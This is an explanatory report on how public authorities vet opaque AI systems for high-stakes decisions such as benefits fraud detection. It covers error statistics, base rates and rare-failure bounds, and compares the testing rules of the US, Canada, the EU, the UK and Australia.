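# Vetting opaque AI systems before high-stakes public decisions: what it can and cannot establish

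## Opaque systems, public decisions and the claims vetting can support

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, whom the police stop, who stays in detention and who gets medical treatment. Some are simple programs that apply the income rules in a statute to the figures on a form. Others are machine-learning models. Developers feed such a model past cases instead of writing each rule, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit those cases.

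A system is opaque when its user cannot inspect or follow how it turns inputs into outputs, because the process is secret, too complex, or both. Vetting covers the checks people make on a system before they let it affect real decisions. Many governments now require extra checks, or heightened vetting, when a decision is high-stakes or a system is opaque. How much those checks can establish depends partly on why the system is opaque.

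### Where opacity comes from

The French Defender of Rights, an independent authority that protects users of public services, notes in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) that people use "black box" to mean either a proprietary system whose source code outsiders may not see or a system too complex to understand easily. A system can also be opaque because the agency that bought it lacks the staff to make sense of it or the contractual right to inspect it.

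Secrecy is the easiest form of opacity to remedy, at least in principle. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, recount that an Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, calling it a vendor's trade secret. The usual defence of such refusals is that rivals would copy the product, and nobody would then pay to develop the next one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, find this defence weak for many public systems. If an agency builds the system itself, the public has already paid for its development. If it orders a bespoke system, the vendor can include the development cost in the price. Copying is a serious concern only for products sold more or less off the shelf, and even for those, a law could delay or limit disclosure without ruling it out.

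Agencies also keep secrets of their own, for fear that people will game the system. The French commission on access to administrative documents refused to release the variables and coefficients that the national family allowance fund uses to pick claimants for inspection, though it approved the release of variables from models no longer in use. The fear of gaming is sometimes justified, but as Cofone and Strandburg point out, claimants can only game characteristics that are easy to change and that alter the score without altering true eligibility. Nobody can game the choice of training data. Agencies should therefore have a duty to disclose, but to a restricted audience where publication would do harm. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests giving researchers and civil society access in secure environments, similar to those that statistical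 agencies provide for research on sensitive personal records.

Disclosure helps much less when a system is opaque because of its complexity. A competent person might understand the system in principle but not in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to work through. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that machine learning is often opaque in principle as well. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. Some methods estimate which inputs mattered most, but different methods can give contradictory answers about the same output.

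Cofone and Strandburg think people exaggerate this problem. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different questions in mind. Possibly nobody can say why a model gave a particular claimant a score of 0.83. But even for a very intricate model, it is possible to say what the developers trained it to predict, on whose records, and how often it is wrong. Complexity is also partly a choice, since a simpler model often performs nearly as well. An agency can pick the simpler model where it must be able to trace each decision, or keep the complex one and rely on evidence about how it behaves.

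Neither remedy helps an agency that has nobody to read the documents. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, covers five federal agencies. Officials at all five described limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Contracts can also limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Its officials then found that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

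State contracts look no better. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were standard boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. These percentages alone do not prove that the contracts are weak, because one strong audit clause may be all a contract needs. In a separate dataset of state AI contracts, the average term was seven years, so an agency that does not negotiate a right at the start could go without it for years.

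*FAR from the APA* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) explains why US federal agencies would find it hard to write better contracts for AI systems. Procurement rules push them towards a fast track for commercial products, on which the government gets roughly the same terms as any other customer. Other customers do not get training data, model weights or audit logs. The paper, which is about agencies that use AI to draft regulations, proposes moving such purchases to the slower, negotiated track. This remedy relies on expertise and bargaining before the contract is signed, which take time and money that disclosure laws do not provide.

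### What makes a public decision high-stakes

A benefits office may run a model similar to a shop's, but it has powers and duties that the shop lacks. It can stop a payment or demand money back, and other public bodies can search and detain people. Much of human rights law, criminal procedure and administrative law exists to protect people against that power, which is why *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* assigns public bodies extra responsibilities when they use AI. The Defender of Rights also observes that customers can opt out of a private service to some extent, while users of public services cannot.

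*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes the duty to give reasons as an obligation to state the legal grounds for a decision and how they bear on the facts of the case, so that the citizen can understand and contest it. Without such reasons, a right of appeal is worth little because the claimant would not know what to dispute. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reason-giving, participation and review as first-order requirements for public-sector AI, alongside accuracy and efficiency.

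Under French law, a person who asks about an administrative decision based on an algorithm is entitled, subject to protected secrets, to learn how much the algorithm contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from, which parameters and weightings it applied to their situation, and which operations it carried out. In 2018 the French Constitutional Council set stricter conditions for fully automated decisions. The authority must be able to explain in detail how the processing worked in the individual case, and it may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human oversight and validation. The duty to disclose weightings may be impossible to meet exactly for a machine-learning model. The Defender of Rights cites the lawyer Winston Maxwell, who holds that explanation methods yield only approximate weights.

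A plausible explanation is not enough either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) insists that an explanation give the actual reasons for a decision, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. It concedes that officials' written explanations have the same weakness, because courts cannot see into an official's mind. This is a fair point against holding machines to a standard that people never met, but an official can at least take responsibility for a stated reason. Tillipman writes in Notice & Comment that when officials rely on a vendor's tool to score bids for public contracts, they can recite the ratings but cannot show the basis for them.

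EU law marks out many such uses as "high-risk" and US federal policy speaks of "high-impact" AI.

### Five claims about a system

People who say that a system "passed its checks" may mean quite different things. Vetting might have to support any of these claims:

1. **Average accuracy.** The system gives the right answer in a stated share of cases.
2. **Equal error rates across groups.** It wrongs, say, women and men, or people of different ethnic origins, equally often.
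3. **An acceptably low rate of rare failures.** Serious errors that happen very seldom are seldom enough.
4. **Better outcomes than the existing process.** People and the public purse do better with the system than with whatever the agency does now.
5. **Lawful reasons in each case.** Every individual decision rests on grounds that the law permits and that the agency can state.

Evidence for one of these claims may be worthless for another. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. According to GAO, the department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing solutions enough to justify its cost. An accuracy figure alone could not have settled that, because someone had to compare the tool with what the department already had.

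### How a test measures error

The usual way to check a fraud-detection tool is to run it on a *test set*, a group of cases that the developers kept out of training and for which someone has established the correct answer, called the *ground truth*. The test set should be large enough for meaningful statistics and resemble the cases the tool will be used on.

Ground truth is often less reliable than the term suggests. An investigator's finding of fraud is a judgment, and agencies seldom investigate claims that nobody suspected, so their records count undetected fraud as honest claims. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that once a system is in use, the correct answers may come late or never.

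Most such tools produce a score, and the agency sets a *threshold* above which the tool flags a claim. The tool can flag an honest claim, which is a *false positive*, or miss a fraudulent one, which is a *false negative*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Officials do not always decide as the public would wish. Cofone and Strandburg give an example from criminal justice, where releasing a defendant who reoffends damages reputations, while unnecessary detention is common and hardly visible. An agency that fears the first mistake will set a lower threshold, so the tool will flag more defendants who would not have reoffended.

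The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly have the property in question, here the share of claims that are fraudulent. It affects the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent more than most people expect.

Suppose an office receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
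|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The tool flags 5,850 people, of whom 900, about 15%, committed fraud. The rates alone give the same result: 0.01 × 0.90 divided by (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) is about 0.154. A 5% false positive rate does not make a flag 95% reliable, because the 5% applies to 99,000 honest people, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 1,000 fraudsters. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, about two-thirds of the people the same tool flagged would have committed fraud.

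Of the five claims, this test bears directly on the one about average accuracy, and even there the headline figure is misleading. The tool classifies 94,950 of 100,000 claims correctly, or about 95%, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 99%. The two error rates and the base rate are far more useful than the average.

They also have a margin of error. If the office tested the tool on 2,000 randomly chosen claims, about 20 would be fraudulent, and catching 18 of them gives the 90%. The 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests, runs from roughly 70% to 97%. The interval accounts only for chance differences in which claims were picked, not for *distribution shift*, a difference between the tested cases and those the tool is later used on. FEMA officials expected this problem with a tool that assesses disaster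 damage from aerial images, which they thought would make errors on images from regions not in its training data.

The test can't show whether error rates are equal across groups unless someone records each claimant's group and counts the errors separately. This takes little work, and Cofone and Strandburg note that an agency can publish such error rates without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system. They would treat large disparities as grounds for demanding further disclosure. Equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable, however. Suppose 1% of claims in one group are fraudulent and 2% in another, and the tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of legitimate ones in both. A flag is then right about 15% of the time in the first group and about 27% in the second.

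A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. More testing would not have resolved the dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that analyses of the same data can yield conflicting verdicts unless someone first specifies the standard.

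The test provides almost no evidence about rare failures. Suppose the tool confuses a claimant with a stranger once in 50,000 claims, and the office cuts off a family's only income as a result. A test set of 2,000 claims has about a 96% chance of containing no such case.

The table also does not show whether the office would do better with the tool. That depends on how much fraud its caseworkers find now and what the office does when the tool flags someone. A phone call to 4,950 honest people is a nuisance, but suspending their payments could leave them unable to pay rent.

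The test does not provide lawful reasons for a decision about an individual claimant. The office still has to say what that claimant did, and the finding that 15% of flagged claimants committed fraud is a fact about 5,850 people.

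## What the rules for public bodies require before deployment

A benefits office that wanted to use the fraud-detection tool from the example above would face different checks in different countries. In the United States, a federal agency would have to test the tool itself or have the vendor run the agency's test data through it. In the European Union (EU), most of the testing would fall to the company that built the tool. A Canadian department would first have to score the tool on a questionnaire, and the score would determine who reviews it. None of these governments would limit how many honest claimants the tool may flag.

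### The US memo on high-impact AI

US federal agencies follow instructions on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their management. The current instructions are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memo usually known as M-25-21. The memo binds agencies but creates no rights for the public.

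The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. A system stays in this category even if an official approves each decision. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing risk for bail and parole, deciding on benefits and immigration status, and detecting fraud against government services.

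The fraud tool is therefore on the list, but the agency could still argue that it does not meet the definition because the investigator's report, not the tool's flag, is the principal basis for stopping a payment. An official would have to put that argument in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, a senior post that the memo requires every agency to fill, and the agency would have to publish a summary. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time.

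The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its practices for high-impact AI. Its definition of AI also leaves out programs that only follow rules people wrote, so the memo does not cover a secret, hand-written benefits formula, however much the formula affects claimants. It does cover simple statistical models. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a risk score for patients at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The score uses logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and the memo applies to it as it would to a large neural network.

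For each high-impact use, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment, a written account of the system's purpose, data, expected benefits and possible harms.
3. Monitor the system in use for adverse effects, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights law.
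4. Train the staff who operate it to interpret its output and act on it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe.
6. Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Most of the evidence available before deployment comes from the test and the impact assessment.

The testing requirement includes a clause for opaque systems. An agency without access to the source code, the model or the data must use other test methods. It can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results.

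An agency gets better evidence by querying the service than by having the vendor run the test. Querying gives it what auditors call black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs, but that is enough to run a test set and count the errors itself. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust that the vendor tested the same version it is selling and reported every result. The agency could protect itself somewhat by sending the test cases and withholding the correct answers, but the memo does not require this.

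A vendor that has seen the test cases might also train its next version on them, which would make that version look better than it is. OMB's memo recommends, but does not require, that agencies make sure vendors are not relying on the test data.

The impact assessment is broader. It must state the expected benefit of the AI "as compared to existing agency processes", which addresses one of the five claims set out above, that people do better with the system than without it. The agency may support that comparison with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, so it need not measure anything. The assessment must also describe the data and their fitness for purpose, the potential effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The summary of the data must mention any information about legally protected classes "when applicable". But the memo does not require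 the agency to count errors separately for each group, so a complete assessment could contain no evidence on equal error rates.

An independent reviewer within the agency, who must not have helped develop the system, then has to check the assessment for concerns and gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk. Once that official signs, the system can go into use. The memo does not require the reviewer to repeat the test, and the reviewer has no veto. OMB also encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept its risks. That official knows the programme well but may also be the person who most wants the new tool.

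### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilot programmes are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. The exemption makes sense because a pilot may be the only way to find out how a tool performs on real cases. But M-25-21 does not define "limited", so a pilot could affect several thousand benefit claims before anyone had completed an impact assessment.

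The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices for a particular system, but only with a written finding that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The second ground can be read fairly broadly. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency then publishes a summary with the justification.

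An agency that does not follow the practices must "safely discontinue" use of the AI unless it has an exemption or a waiver. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they were following the practices.

This sanction is strong, but it mostly punishes missing procedures. An agency must stop using a system that has no impact assessment. For a system that makes too many errors, the memo requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue use when the AI "is not performing at an appropriate level", and to stop using it if proper risk mitigation is impossible. The agency decides what level is appropriate, and it can wait until it has seen the test results to do so.

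Outsiders would struggle to challenge that judgment because agencies do not have to publish the test results or the impact assessment. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, their compliance plans, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact.

### What changed from the Biden memo

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in March 2024. Friedler and Selbst compare the two memos and are struck by how much stayed the same. M-25-21 keeps the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories, and the rule that agencies must follow the minimum practices or stop using the system. Friedler has a stake in the comparison, having worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and contributed to the earlier memo. Still, M-25-21 does contain the provisions their argument relies on, which cover testing, impact assessment,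 internal review and stopping use.

M-25-21 merged M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights, the second of which carried additional duties, into one "high-impact" category. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer includes voting infrastructure or a range of education systems, such as those that detect cheating or influence admissions. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision, or let people opt out of such decisions. The right to appeal remains, but it is hard to use for someone who does not know AI was involved.

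The rules on discrimination also became narrower. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. The new memo refers only to violations of law. Friedler and Selbst think the narrowing matters more because a 2025 executive order rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. Proof of intent is seldom available for an opaque model. Unequal error rates are easier to find, but they are evidence of effects rather than intent.

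Other cuts are harder to interpret. The earlier memo required agencies to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies, at least where they could not quantify its benefits. The new one keeps the comparison with existing processes but drops the sentence about alternative strategies. The text also shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, so some detail may have been lost in editing, and Friedler and Selbst admit that it is often impossible to tell when that happened.

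They attribute the continuity to government's need for "intermediate instruments", documents that turn broad principles into steps an agency can take and OMB can check. The 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000 AI uses, including detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB has neither the staff nor the expertise to write rules for each. They conclude that such requirements will necessarily focus mostly on procedures rather than outcomes.

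That is a good argument against a single error limit for the whole government, but not against requiring each agency to set its own limit before testing. OMB could check that an agency had set one without knowing anything about the subject the system deals with.

### Testing rights in US contracts

An agency can test a vendor's system only if the contract allows it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued on the same day as M-25-21, covers purchases. According to Friedler and Selbst, it requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices.

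In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, introduced more specific terms. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the new clause covers purchases, such as chatbots and AI-enabled document tools, in which a large language model is a material feature and processes government data. The clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a departure from the normal purchasing regulations that GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. It overrides conflicting terms of service, which addresses part of the problem agencies have when they buy commercial products on the vendor's usual terms.

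The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use at any time. Will (2026) notes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a June draft had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed".

The government can test the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for users. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, considers this better than a demonstration on a separate copy, which might behave differently. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces needed for testing. A contract clause with these terms would have put FEMA in a better position when it bought its disaster-planning tool.

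The clause also covers models that change after the first test. Before replacing one, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. It must report within seven days any material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards. But as Zava points out, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may learn of it only after the altered model has handled real cases. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

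These rights improve black-box testing but do not reveal the model's internal workings. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must summarize the intermediate steps the system records, but the clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The larger limitation is that the clause covers only systems that contain a language model. An agency that buys a conventional fraud score or face-recognition system, which contains none, must negotiate its own testing rights.

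### Canada: a questionnaire and four levels

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative policy for federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019, and the government has amended it several times since. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including programs that follow hand-written rules, so it would cover the secret benefits formula that the US memo does not. Systems still in a test environment are exempt.

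Before a system goes into production, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions. Most are about risk: what kind of decision the system supports, whether its effects are reversible, what data it uses and how vulnerable the people affected are. Others are about mitigation, such as consultation and data checks. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system at one of four levels:

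| Level | Score | Expected effect of the decision | Peer review | Who approves the system |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversible | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible | At least one expert | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

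The experts may come from a university, a non-governmental organisation, a specialised contractor or another part of government. The department publishes their review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

Peer review becomes stricter as the level rises, but the basic testing duty is the same for all four levels. Before launch, the department must test the data and the underlying model for unintended biases and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes, and check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. A Level IV system gets more reviewers than a Level II system, but the Directive does not require a larger test set or a lower error rate for it.

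A department can also lower its system's risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. A system with a risk score of 80% would then fall from Level IV to Level III. It would need one expert instead of two, and the Treasury Board would no longer have to approve it. The mitigation may well have made the system safer, but the points are based on the measures a department reports, and the questionnaire does not measure how much they reduced the harm.

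Friedler and Selbst also see a trade-off in using a single score. It makes the assessment simpler to complete, which may make departments more willing to cooperate, but it lets strength in one area compensate for weakness in another. They also note that the written explanations departments enter in the text boxes do not affect the score. They consider the rule on who has to sign the only solid barrier to deployment.

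Canada's rules on access and publication are better than the US memo's. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test the software for audits, investigations and court proceedings, and to authorise outsiders to review it. The department must also publish the results of the questionnaire, so outsiders can see how it rated its own system even if they cannot see how often the system errs.

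### The EU: testing by the provider

The EU's AI Act is a law that applies to companies as well as public bodies. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. An agency that buys a tool is normally only a deployer, but one that builds a tool for its own use has the duties of both.

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding eligibility for public benefits, assessing evidence or the risk of offending for the police, examining asylum applications, and many uses of biometric identification. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals. The fraud tool is less clearly covered than under the US memo, which names fraud detection. The EU list covers systems that public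 authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An authority might argue that a tool does none of this if it only selects claims for investigation.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before supplying it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough before it runs the test, so it can't see a 5% false positive rate and then decide that 5% is acceptable. This requirement is the main thing the US memo lacks.

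Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom deployers will use the system, and reflect the place and setting of use. A provider that tested a benefits tool only on claims from one large city would have trouble justifying its use in rural areas. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under some conditions, it may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to do so.

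Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The declared figure comes from the provider's test, not from the deployer's own cases. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It has no general duty to repeat the accuracy test before first use, whereas a US agency that follows M-25-21 must organise a test even if the vendor has already done one.

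### Who checks the provider

Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, most providers do this themselves by checking their own quality management and technical documentation. They also sign a declaration and register the system. Self-assessment applies to systems for benefits, asylum, policing and the courts unless they involve biometrics.

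Biometric systems may need an outside examiner. A provider may choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied the harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards organisations. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has not applied them in full, it must use a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to do such assessments. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

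An outside examiner has much better access than a US agency that can only query a service. It can see the training and test data, demand further tests and, if dissatisfied, run tests itself. When other reasonable means have failed, it can also get access to the model and its parameters. The examiner therefore has *inside access*, meaning it can examine the system's code, parameters, training data or development records. However, the rules require this outside examination for only a small group of systems, and providers in that group can avoid it by following the standards.

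Article 27 requires public bodies themselves to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, unless the system manages critical infrastructure. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must notify the supervisory authority of the result but do not need its approval. They can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. The article does not require them to measure error rates. The assessment is useful because it makes the public body consider what happens to a wrongly flagged claimant, which the provider may not know.

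A summary of this assessment goes into an EU database. The public can read the entries for most systems. But entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where the state has the most power over people, are in a restricted section and do not include the summary.

If a system does not comply, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Supervisory authorities can order these steps and can obtain documentation, data and in some cases source code. For exceptional reasons such as public security, an authority can allow a system to be used before its conformity assessment. In urgent cases, the police can start using a system and apply for permission afterwards, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

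### When the EU duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late, and Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, which include almost all the public decisions described here, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

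The high-risk rules generally cover a system already in use only if someone significantly changes its design after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to do so. An agency that starts using a benefits tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the conformity assessment that the same tool would need if it were introduced a month later. Data protection, equality and administrative law would still apply in the meantime.

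### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the bodies attached to them, to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. Each record describes the tool's purpose, data, oversight and risks. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) recommends but does not require testing before deployment. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for individuals.

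The strongest duty may come from equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to satisfy itself that its live face recognition software was free of racial or sex bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty. A public body in Britain therefore cannot answer questions about how it checked for bias just by citing a vendor's secrecy. The judgment did not specify a test or an acceptable difference in error rates.

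Australia also relies on policy. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect in December 2025 and phases in its requirements. Agencies must name accountable officials, publish a statement about how they use AI, keep an internal register, and do their own impact assessments for uses that meet certain criteria. Uses rated high-risk need oversight from a board or senior executive.

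### No error limits and no minimum test size

None of these texts sets a numerical error limit or a minimum test size. The Canadian percentages are calculated from answers to a questionnaire, and the figures of 15 and 30 in the GSA clause are numbers of days.

The EU comes closest, because the provider must at least set thresholds in advance. But suppose the vendor of the fraud tool requires it to catch at least 85% of fraudulent claims and flag no more than 6% of honest ones. The tool passes by catching 90% and flagging 5%. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, about 85% of the claims it flags are still honest. A supervisory authority could object that the thresholds do not suit the tool's purpose, but the Act provides no figure to compare them with.

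The test might also be too small to support the result. A tool that catches 18 of 20 fraudulent claims, as in the earlier example, meets the 85% threshold, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The Act requires test data to have suitable statistical properties, but it does not specify how certain the provider must be that the tool meets the threshold. European standards could fill this gap for some uses.

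| | United States (M-25-21) | Canada | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Agency, or vendor using the agency's data | Department | Provider, usually the vendor | Department, mainly under guidance | Agency, mainly under guidance |
| **With what access** | Outputs or vendor-run results suffice | Licence must allow access for audits and investigations | Provider has full access; outside examiners can see data and, as a last resort, the model | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
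| **Against what pass mark** | None set in advance | None; a score determines the procedures | Provider's own thresholds, set before testing | None | None |
| **How independently** | Reviewer inside the agency, without a veto | Level I: none; II and III: one expert; IV: two | Self-assessment, except for some biometric systems | No general outside review | Internal, with senior oversight of high-risk uses |
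| **What is published** | Inventory and summaries of waivers | Questionnaire results and peer review or summary | Database entry, restricted for police, migration and border uses | Transparency record | General statement on AI use |
| **What happens on failure** | Agency must stop non-compliant use | Treasury Board can take administrative measures | Provider must correct or withdraw the system; authorities can order it | Courts can rule the use unlawful | Agency decides, subject to general law |

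## Statistical theory: what testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a benefits office tests its fraud tool on 1,000 claims, and the tool never confuses a claimant with someone else. If the office makes 2 million decisions a year, this result is still compatible with about 6,000 such mistakes a year. The calculation behind this figure also shows how many tests the office would need to support a stronger claim.

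### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the true failure rate, the chance that the tool makes this mistake on a randomly drawn claim. The tool avoids the mistake on one claim with probability 1 − p. If the claims are independent, meaning that the result on one does not change the chance of failure on another, the tool avoids the mistake on all n claims with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean results is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean test practically rules that rate out. At 0.1% the chance is 37%, and a clean test is hardly surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The rate at which a clean test has exactly a 5% chance is the *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. It solves

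(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 2 million decisions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |

Running the tool on 300,000 old claims may take only a night, but establishing the correct answers to check it against takes far longer. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes per claim, 300,000 claims take 100,000 hours, or roughly 60 years of one person's full-time work. The last row requires more claims than the office decides in a year.

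The actual failure rate may be far below the bound if the test was small. The tool in the earlier example confused a claimant with a stranger once in 50,000 claims and would very probably pass 2,000 tests. The office could then claim only that the rate was below 0.15%, 75 times the true figure.

"95% confidence" is also easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean test would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. If an agency tested twenty tools, each with a failure rate of 0.3%, on 1,000 claims apiece, it should expect about one to pass without an error.

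With one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the office would need about 474,000 tests to support the claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000, instead of the 300,000 needed with no failures.

### Small groups and stratified samples

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose the office wants to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 for a group that makes up 2% of claimants. It needs 300,000 cases from that group without a failure. If it draws claims at random from all claimants, only one in fifty will come from the group, so it has to draw 15 million.

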